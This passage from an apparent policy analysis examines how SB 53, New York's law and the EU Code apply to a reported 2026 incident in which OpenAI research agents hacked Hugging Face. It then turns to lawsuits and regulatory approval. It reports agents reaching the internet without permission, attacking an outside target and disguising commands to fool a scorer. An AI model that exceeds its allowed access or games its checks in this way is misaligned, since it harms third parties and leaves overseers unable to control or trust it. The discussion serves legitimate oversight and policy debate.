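It probably didn't. OpenAI may not have had to report to either state at all, because a critical safety incident has to fit one of four descriptions. The theft or alteration of a model's weights, or a loss of control, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, but the damage at Hugging Face seems to have been far below $1 billion.

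The fourth description is a closer fit, though a lawyer could argue either way about whether it applies. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Some agents did disguise their commands, but apparently to fool the scorer, and OpenAI says it saw no effect on its monitoring logs.

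If the deception is what made the incident reportable, the reporting period might also have started later. If OpenAI first learned of the disguised commands on 10 August, during the outside inquiry, its report would have been due in New York on 13 August and in California on 25 August, a month or more after the attack.

Counting the reporting deadline from discovery gives a company with poor monitoring more time. The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 described the limit as 15 days from the incident, which would have made a report on the Hugging Face attack due on 26 July. The enacted text counts from discovery, which gave OpenAI nine more days. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law sets a deadline for detecting an incident, but New York's wording is somewhat better because a developer that already has the facts cannot delay its report by postponing the conclusion that an incident occurred.

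The European Code comes closest to covering the attack directly. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, which makes the deadline 25 July. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was already on sale. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover the research model's actions.

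Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed anything in California. Incident reports there are exempt from public records requests, and the state's yearly summary, which starts in 2027, will give only anonymous totals.

### Investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in September 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and said his office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. The headline of Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* suggests he was not the first official to demand documents. The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI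 and other developers.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, adds that the state blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

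No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's own timeline supports part of the case, since staff had seen forbidden internet access in May and had let a test continue after the June alert. The choice of Hugging Face as a target was much harder to foresee. The complaint also says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in OpenAI's published account, its own security tool raised the alarm first.

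The cover page of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state has good reasons to use the older laws. SB 53 provides for a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The older laws also don't require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 leaves such laws in place, so the state can bring its most important enforcement action on frontier safety without relying on the statute it wrote for that purpose.

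The dispute also shows how little a subpoena may produce. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the attorney general got less in about seven weeks than the three invited investigators did in six days. A lawsuit helps the state because a judge can order the company to hand over documents, but that can take a long time.

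Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under its law on unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the defendants put speed to market ahead of users' safety and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The case concerns harm to users, including self-harm and violence, which the frontier laws mostly do not cover.

### Do self-written frameworks reward vagueness?

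A law that punishes companies for breaking their own safety commitments gives them a reason to make weaker ones. For example, one developer's framework might forbid release unless skilled attackers need at least 40 hours to bypass the model's filters, while another's requires only "appropriate" protection. If both developers release models whose filters can be bypassed in 30 hours, only the first has clearly broken the law, although the two models are equally easy to misuse.

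In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Because OpenAI had written the passage, it stood to benefit from its own unclear wording.

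Companies can also keep their more ambitious statements out of the legally binding text. OpenAI already has separate frameworks for its legal obligations and its own approach to severe risks. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change, but the law had increased the consequences of breaking a firm promise. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

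Supporters of these laws see publication as a first step. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation without halting AI development. Regulators who have read several years of frameworks and incident reports should write better standards than legislators could today. The laws also limit evasion, because a developer must address all ten subjects and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or compliance. A company with no thresholds would have to say so or break the law.

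That is a good argument for publication, but publication alone is not enough, because a ban on false statements does little about statements too vague to be false. Legislators could remove much of the incentive to be vague by specifying what a framework must contain, such as a measurable limit for each danger and the test that would show when a model had crossed it. A developer could still choose a lenient limit, but readers could compare it with its rivals' limits. New York's office may be able to add some of these requirements through its power to make rules.

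### Could a regulator approve models?

Requiring approval before release avoids that problem because a developer cannot launch until it has satisfied somebody else. Critics usually object that officials would be too slow and would not understand the models well enough.

How quickly a regulator can review models depends partly on how much money it has. If five developers each released ten models a year and each review took a team three weeks, one team could review about 17 models a year, so the regulator would need three teams. Each release would still wait three weeks, which is not absurd given that OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model's cyber abilities. Small updates are harder to handle. Reviewing every update would delay harmless fixes, including safety fixes, but a regulator that exempted small updates might have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o.

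The objection about skill is stronger. Drug regulators have established methods for clinical trials, but nobody has a settled way to show that a powerful model is aligned. A government office that approved models without such a method might mainly give the public false confidence, and the developer would have an official certificate to show in court.

Like auditors, regulators could avoid some of this by basing their decisions only on plain facts. They could refuse a release if the developer had not tested the version it meant to sell, had left serious findings from government testers unanswered, or could not show that its monitors were running. They could also get help from CAISI, whose staff already test frontier models.

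A government that can block a release might also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. Narrow legal grounds, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce the danger. A deadline for the decision would help too, but lawmakers would have to choose whether a model is approved or stays blocked when the deadline passes. With automatic approval, an understaffed office will let dangerous models through, but if the model stays blocked, the office can stop a company by doing nothing.

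A new type of airliner needs official approval before it carries passengers, but the Illinois law requires nothing similar for a frontier model. Supporters of regulation often compare AI with older technologies. At the law's signing, according to the Daily Herald, state representative Daniel Didech argued that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards so that people could trust them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests they did not expect it to delay their releases much.

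Approval tied to release would also miss research models that a developer never means to sell, as would the standards body that Hassabis proposed. The evaluators that the SAFE AI draft would place inside companies could catch such models if they had access to internal systems and the authority to stop a test.
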